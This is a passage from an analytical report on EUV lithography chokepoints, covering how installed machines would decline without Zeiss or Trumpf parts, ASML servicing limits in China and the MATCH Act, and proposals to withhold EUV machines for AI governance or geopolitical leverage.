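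Now suppose both suppliers have stopped, and that each year 10 percent of machines need a laser module and 5 percent need a Zeiss module other than the collector. Of 360 machines, 36 would need a laser module in the first year and 18 would need a Zeiss module. If each failure permanently stopped a machine, about 52 machines would stop, because one or two would have both failures.

But most machines with a failed laser still have a working Zeiss module. Engineers could use 18 of these modules to repair machines in which only the Zeiss module has failed. About 36 machines would then be out of action, the same number as if only the laser modules had failed.

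| Years after the spares run out | Working machines without sharing | Working machines with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 1 | 308 | 324 |
| 2 | 263 | 292 |
| 3 | 225 | 262 |
| 5 | 164 | 213 |

If chipmakers repair machines with parts from broken ones, the part that fails most often determines how fast the number of working machines falls. Failures of a second part add little to the loss, because machines that are already broken supply the replacements.

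Sharing parts could help more if a machine contains several identical ones. If the drive laser's four large amplifiers were interchangeable, a laser with one broken amplifier could supply three working ones to other machines, so 36 failures would disable only nine machines. It is unclear whether Trumpf's amplifiers are interchangeable, since each handles a different amount of power.

Sharing parts would work less well in practice than in the table. The machines belong to competitors, and TSMC has little reason to give parts to Samsung. Older and newer models use different modules. Engineers would also need time to move a part, clean it and recalibrate the machine, and they might damage some parts. If the assumed failure rates are right, the real decline would probably lie between the two columns, but failures may become more frequent as the machines age.

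Chipmakers could protect AI chips from much of this decline. If AI chips took up half of all EUV capacity, the number of machines could fall by half before AI production had to shrink, provided that chipmakers gave up everything else they make with EUV. At a decline of 10 percent a year, the number of machines would take more than six years to halve. But phone and computer makers have contracts, and governments would be unlikely to let other industries run out of chips, so AI production would probably start shrinking much earlier.

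Losing Zeiss looks more dangerous for installed machines than losing Trumpf, mainly because every machine regularly needs a new collector. If Trumpf stopped, most machines would probably still be working after three years. ASML might also have a replacement laser by then, and that laser's supplier could perhaps make spare modules for the older ones.

### Servicing limits on older machines in China

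Nobody has cut off the supply of spare parts to EUV machines on a large scale. The closest comparison is ASML's immersion DUV machines in China. The United States has tried for several years to restrict their maintenance because Chinese chipmakers use them with multiple patterning to make advanced chips.

In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other engineers could continue. In 2024, US officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China. The Netherlands extended its export controls to more immersion machines that September, but did not end all servicing. In April 2026 ASML was still often maintaining the machines on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington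 think tank that wants governments to stop this maintenance.

Chinese production of advanced chips grew throughout this period. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 and has since been developing a 5-nanometre process, though the institute estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20 percent. Huawei aims to have 1.6 million AI processor dies made in 2026, and the institute expects China's machines to be able to produce that many.

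This growth is weak evidence of how machines fare without maintenance, because ASML never stopped maintaining them. Chinese chipmakers also kept buying more, and the institute estimates that they acquired about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. The new machines could easily have hidden any decline in the older ones' reliability.

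#### The MATCH Act

A complete end to servicing would be a much better test, and the US Congress is considering one. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. According to IO+, the original bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries 150 days to match American restrictions. If they refused, the United States could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would have to stop supplying maintenance, software updates and spare parts for its machines in China.

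In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the act in November. On 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister planned to travel to Washington to try to block it.

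The same day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes a softened version of the act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy.

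It is less clear what remains of the ban on servicing. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news digest, cites a South China Morning Post report that the bill still presses allies to end servicing at Chinese factories. Such pressure could be much weaker than the original deadline. On the morning of 9 December, the bill still needed final votes in both chambers.

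If servicing did end, the first problems could appear within months. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. If maintenance dates are evenly spread, half of the 300 machines would be overdue after three months and all of them after six. An overdue machine can keep running, but it may print less accurately or break down more often.

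Chinese chipmakers would try to do the work themselves. Critics of the act predicted in IO+ that they would take machines apart, modify them and copy the parts. They would have more than 300 machines to take parts from. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese engineers have already built their own tools for making advanced chips on ASML's older equipment. The institute has an interest in showing that China depends on ASML's help, and ASML in showing that a ban would fail, so neither side's prediction settles how long the machines would last.

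#### Why DUV machines are an imperfect guide to EUV

The DUV machines in Chinese factories are easier to keep running than EUV machines. A DUV machine has no tin debris to damage its optics, and its glass lenses are less fragile than EUV mirror coatings. Its laser is easier to replace, because Cymer and Gigaphoton both make such lasers and the Chinese company RSLaser is developing its own. Some other parts can be bought second-hand. Even if Chinese factories ran DUV machines for years without ASML, TSMC might not be able to run EUV machines for as long without new collectors.

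EUV owners would also be better off than Chinese factories under a servicing ban, which would take away ASML's engineers, software and spare parts all at once. If Zeiss or Trumpf alone stopped delivering, TSMC and Samsung would still have ASML's full support. ASML could move parts between machines, adjust the software to cope with weaker light and help a new supplier make the missing component. If a fire rather than an export ban had caused the stop, the supplier's own staff might also be able to help.

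Evidence from China would therefore be most useful for judging individual parts. If servicing ended, the order in which Chinese machines failed would show which DUV components engineers can repair or copy. Wafer stages, electronics and control software have close counterparts in EUV machines, so lessons about repairing or copying them would carry over fairly well. The EUV collector has no counterpart in a DUV machine, so only tests on EUV machines with worn collectors could show how long chipmakers can manage without new ones.

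## Proposals to withhold optics, lasers or EUV machines

Governments could also deliberately stop deliveries of optics, lasers or finished EUV machines. Some have proposed this to slow AI development, and others to win concessions in a political or trade dispute. If the Netherlands withheld finished machines, the supply of new AI servers would begin to be affected after about nine to 17 months. If Germany withheld optics or lasers, the effect would take longer, because ASML could keep finishing machines for another three to six months.

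### Who could legally stop a delivery

ASML needs a licence to export EUV machines from the EU because they count as dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. EU law sets common rules for these goods, but each country issues its own licences, so the Dutch government decides on exports from Veldhoven. According to *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024), the Dutch government approved a licence for China in 2018. It withdrew the licence in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026).

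The Dutch government can block the export of an EUV machine without a new law. But officials normally refuse an export licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer might do with the goods. Refusing TSMC a machine in order to slow AI would be new, and ASML could challenge the decision in court.

Germany has limited control over what Zeiss and Trumpf supply to ASML, because the deliveries stay inside the EU. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation mainly covers exports to countries outside the bloc, and only a short list of especially sensitive goods needs a licence to move between member countries. A member country can also require a licence for goods that pass through another member country on their way out of the EU, but not for goods that are processed further there, as the optics are when ASML builds them into a machine.

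To stop these deliveries, Germany would probably have to use its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which lets the government block individual transactions that threaten essential security interests. The EU treaties allow members to restrict trade with each other on public security grounds, but the Netherlands or the European Commission could challenge the restrictions in court. Germany could more easily stop Zeiss or Trumpf from sending a controlled part directly to a factory in Taiwan, because ordinary export rules would apply.

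The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a 2023 law for responding to foreign countries that use economic pressure to change European policy. It allows tariffs, export restrictions and other countermeasures if a qualified majority of governments agrees, according to CSIS's *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* That majority is at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single country has a veto. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* lists deterring coercion and starting talks as the law's other functions.

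The German foreign-policy institute SWP (2026) calls the Anti-Coercion Instrument the EU's most powerful economic tool but warns that its procedures are lengthy. The EU has never used it. The instrument would not cover a ban meant only to slow AI, because the EU must first establish that a foreign country is coercing it.

The United States also claims the right to restrict exports of machines that ASML builds in Europe. A foreign product usually needs an American licence if American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. In October 2023 the United States lowered this threshold to zero for some of ASML's DUV machines bound for advanced chip factories in China, so a single American part is enough to require a licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule goes further and covers foreign goods made with American technology or software.

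EUV machines contain a lot of American technology, including light-source modules from San Diego and mask-handling modules from Connecticut. ASML also builds them under a licence from the US Department of Energy, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an analysis based on interviews with former US and Dutch officials.

### Proposals to slow AI

The most sweeping proposal is an EU ban on exporting EUV machines and their optics. ASML and Zeiss are in the EU and no other company can replace them, so Europe could in principle demand concessions by threatening to hold back AI development.

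A ban would certainly end the growth in the number of machines, but AI compute would keep growing. In the earlier example, AI compute from new chips multiplied by 2.3 each year. If EUV capacity stopped growing, AI's rising share of it and the gains in compute per exposure would still give a yearly factor of

1.26 × 1.41 ≈ 1.8

After three years, factories would be making AI compute at 5.6 times the starting annual rate with the ban, and 12.6 times without it. The ban would cut that year's production by more than half, but production would still be rising.

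Much of the harm would fall on makers of phones and computers. If AI's share of a fixed EUV capacity rose from 23 to 46 percent, all other chips together would lose 30 percent of their exposures. A ban that included collectors and other spare parts would eventually reduce AI chip production as well, but it would do even more damage to the rest of the electronics industry. It would not affect the AI chips already in data centres.

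#### Registers, quotas and treaties

More detailed proposals treat control of EUV machines as one measure among several. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could prevent AI training runs above a set amount of computation. An international body, modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants, would keep a register of critical chipmaking equipment. The register's top tier includes EUV machines and, as examples of key optics and lasers, "Zeiss SMT lenses, Cymer lasers". These examples fit DUV machines better than EUV machines and leave out Trumpf.

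Companies would have to declare each transfer, tag the parts and admit inspectors. Anyone who hid a transfer could lose access to listed equipment or face sanctions. A register of these transfers looks practical for optics because Zeiss has a single customer, ASML, which plans only 65 Low-NA machines in 2026, so inspectors could account for each set.

The register is meant to prevent secret chip production. To limit legal production, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas for high-performance AI chips, like the yearly quotas US authorities set for controlled drugs. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography machines. Quotas would act much faster than a ban on new machines because they would also cover chips made on installed machines. They would not restrict chips for phones and ordinary computers.

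Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could cross critical thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If Zeiss stopped delivering in early 2027, the supply of AI servers would not be affected until 2028 or 2029, possibly after those thresholds had been crossed. They set out what a pause would require if governments wanted one, without assuming that governments are ready to act.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have inspectors monitor the production of AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. If monitoring failed or smuggling continued, countries could ban the production of all new AI chips.

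The draft also raises the possibility of a country joining the treaty, building up its own chip industry and then withdrawing. Its factories could keep producing AI chips for many years. This is probably the best reason to control EUV machines as well as chips. Once a machine is running in such a country, other governments can withhold parts for it but cannot take it back, so they have to decide whether to allow the delivery before ASML makes it.

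In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would control the chip supply chain and could refuse advanced chips to any country that became an unregulated "compute haven". The agreement would withhold finished chips rather than the machines that make them, so it would take effect sooner and mainly affect the target country. It would need the United States to cooperate, since Nvidia and most other AI chip designers are based there.

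Controls on EUV machines could also give governments time to put other safeguards in place. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips to count computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If development had begun in 2026, the meters would be in wide use between about late 2031 and 2034. By the estimate given earlier, China could be making commercial chips on its own EUV machines between 2032 and 2039. The meters might therefore come into wide use only just before chipmaking spreads beyond the countries that ASML supplies, or slightly too late.

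### The Greenland dispute

On 17 January 2026, US President Donald Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries to force Denmark to sell Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10 percent in February and remain until the United States could buy the island, according to ECFR's *Keep ice cool* (2026). They would rise to 25 percent by June, according to Fattahi's *Greenland Tariffs* (2026). The eight countries included Germany, home of Zeiss and Trumpf, and the Netherlands, home of ASML.

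The EU considered counter-tariffs and the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Dutch think tank DenkWerk called for Europe to use its position in chipmaking as leverage. The European Council on Foreign Relations advised governments to put unity first, identify where they had leverage and consider delaying to gain time.

An export ban would have been hard to aim at the United States alone. The Dutch government could have refused licences for machines going to American factories, such as those of Intel and Micron. But TSMC makes most of American AI companies' processors in Taiwan. To put pressure on Nvidia and its customers, the Netherlands would have had to withhold machines from Taiwan, which had no part in the dispute. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would have been an awkward legal basis for that, since its purpose is to pressure the coercing country.

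The ban would also have been far too slow to affect chip supplies before the tariffs began. If the Netherlands had stopped exports in January, the first shortage of AI servers would have appeared between about October 2026 and June 2027. A threat could have worked sooner, because investors react at once and chipmakers waiting for machines would have lobbied Washington. No government is known to have held back an EUV machine over Greenland.

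### Germany's study of Chinese dependence

In July 2026, officials in Berlin were quietly looking for China's economic weak points in case of a trade war with the EU, according to *Tysklands hemliga drag mot Kina* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article based on Bloomberg's reporting. They analysed trade flows, supply chains and company data. The first companies they identified included Trumpf, Carl Zeiss and the chip-industry suppliers Siltronic, Aixtron and SUSS MicroTec.

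The study is one of 34 confidential measures that Germany's National Security Council has drawn up to reduce strategic dependence, after China restricted exports in a 2025 dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Nobody has announced a date or a condition for using the study's results. Jürgen Matthes of the German Economic Institute told Bloomberg that the aim should be to keep such tools for negotiations rather than use them all. Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform said that Berlin wanted to show it could impose consequences.

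China has no known EUV machines, so Germany could not threaten to stop maintaining them. In lithography, China depends on Zeiss for the lenses in ASML's DUV machines. The report's sources thought that withholding service and spare parts for equipment already in China would put more pressure on the country than banning new exports. It would also affect factories sooner. But Zeiss sells lithography optics only to ASML, so Germany would need Dutch help to cut off Chinese chipmakers.

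The European Council on Foreign Relations has explored a broader Dutch ban on DUV exports to China if talks about Chinese export controls fail. Tom's Hardware reported that this could cost ASML a quarter of its revenue. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which European manufacturers need. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has stressed that the dependence is mutual.

### What withholding would cost Europe

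A complete ban on EUV exports would hurt ASML and its suppliers at once. At 2025 prices, the 65 Low-NA machines planned for 2026 are worth about €15 billion, roughly a third of ASML's expected sales. Much of the loss would fall on other European companies because, according to Dylan, ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, most of it in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s invisible hand in the chip race* reports that ASML and the Belgian research institute imec are wary of becoming geopolitical tools.

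A government could limit the damage by delaying machines instead of banning them. Customers want more machines than ASML can build, so most would presumably still take theirs after a three-month delay. But a delay that short would put little pressure on anyone, since it would hold up about 16 machines, or 4 percent of those expected to be in use at the end of 2026.

American retaliation could be worse than the lost sales. The United States could stop deliveries from San Diego, leaving ASML unable to build EUV machines for any customer. *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay on European economic power, adds that the Netherlands relies on the United States for financial infrastructure, cloud computing and military protection. Several of Dylan's interviewees doubted that the Dutch could win such a dispute.

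American chipmakers and AI companies would suffer too if Washington shut down ASML's production, which makes that threat less credible. But the Dutch economy is much smaller, and ASML is a far larger part of it. Other European countries or a wider coalition of middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, could share the losses. But Washington could then offer members separate deals, and those with the most to lose would be tempted to accept.

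Withholding machines could also encourage other countries to develop their own. *The Limits of Leverage* compares economic chokepoints to a bee sting, which works only once. It also lists China among the buyers of ASML's EUV machines, though China has never bought one, and this error slightly weakens its argument. ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites China's EUV prototype as a sign that pressure speeds up the development of domestic technology.

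An embargo on the United States could have a similar effect, because the American start-ups xLight and Substrate would gain eager customers and probably more government money. However, developing a second source of EUV optics would still take an estimated six to twelve years, so Europe would not lose its position during a single dispute. The greater risk is that customers would stop trusting ASML and pay for alternatives even after deliveries resumed.

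### Whether Europe can use its position

Several European think tanks see ASML as a source of strength. In their work for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk argue for "sovereignty through indispensability", as Casteels describes their position. Europe would strengthen the parts of the supply chain that other countries cannot do without, rather than try to make every kind of chip itself. An article in Encompass turns this into a test for state aid, which should extend a European chokepoint, build a plausible new one or reduce a foreign one.

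The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that allies and rivals would have a reason to keep selling chips to Europe as long as they depended on European technology. Europe might then never have to withhold anything. Chatham House gives similar advice to middle powers, using ASML as its example.

Casteels objects that Europe cannot use its monopoly freely. Less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue came from Europe in 2025, much of its technology is American, and US law applies to most of its products. Each European country also decides its own export licences, so the US can pressure the Dutch government alone. When Congress began to debate the MATCH Act, the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against it but did not threaten to withhold machines.

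ASML's foreign customers can't buy EUV machines from anyone else, which weakens Casteels's point about the market. The dependence on American parts and the division of powers within Europe are more serious obstacles. They leave the Netherlands exposed to pressure that the EU as a whole could resist more easily.

#### The negotiations over DUV machines

The best evidence comes from the talks of 2022 to 2024, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict DUV exports to China. The Dutch seemed at first to have some influence. In October 2022, Washington restricted its own equipment makers, which a senior official called a "down payment" to its allies. After the Netherlands agreed to a deal in January 2023, Dutch licences let ASML continue some shipments to China for another year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

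The former officials whom Dylan interviewed gave a different explanation. They said the United States would have restricted its own companies only if it expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking, and that the US and Dutch governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. According to them, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences after US officials noticed how many machines ASML was shipping. The United States could have imposed the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start, they said, but didn't, mainly because President Joe Biden valued alliances. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

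The United States did worry that European companies might remove American technology from their products to escape its rules, and this played a part. Centre for European Reform (2024) noted the concern, and some of Dylan's interviewees recalled it. For EUV machines the threat is distant, because ASML would have to move or replace the production in San Diego without interrupting deliveries.

The interviews are useful but concern a different case from an EUV embargo. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American companies, so the talks do not show how Washington would have reacted. ASML also had a competitor, Nikon, in immersion DUV machines, but it has none in EUV. If EUV machines become the main limit on AI compute in 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects, losing access to them would harm the United States much more than it would have in 2023.

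The United States can also use its export law to stop ASML from shipping machines to China, but not to make ASML ship them to Arizona. For that it would need other forms of pressure, such as tariffs, sanctions or control of the company itself. In *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's future with AI, the White House issues an ultimatum in 2031 because it wants direct control of ASML, Europe's last source of leverage. Even with control of ASML, the United States would still need optics from Oberkochen and lasers from Ditzingen, so the scenario would be less one-sided if Germany and the Netherlands acted together.

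#### Acting together

Van der Lugt describes American pressure on ASML as a problem for all of Europe. An earlier Dutch cabinet proposed closer coordination of export restrictions under the Dual-Use Regulation, according to Techzine's *ASML turmoil drives Netherlands to better EU coordination on exports*. If EU member countries decided together, Washington would find it harder to deal with the Netherlands alone, but the Netherlands would have to give the others a say over its most valuable company.

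European governments have not always agreed on how to deal with Washington. According to Brookings, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chips, minerals and energy, in late June 2026, only after France dropped its opposition. Membership may improve supplies, but it also ties Europe more closely to the United States, which it would need to resist.

Dylan sets three conditions for a weaker country to have real leverage over a stronger one. The stronger country must be unable to replace what it would lose, the loss must hurt it more than it hurts the weaker country, and the weaker country must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. EUV machines clearly meet the first condition. The second is uncertain, because Europe would lose sales as soon as an embargo began, while American AI companies would feel the shortage about a year later. The third is the hardest for the Netherlands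 to meet alone. A joint policy with Germany and the rest of the EU would improve its chances, but the governments would have to agree on it before a crisis began.
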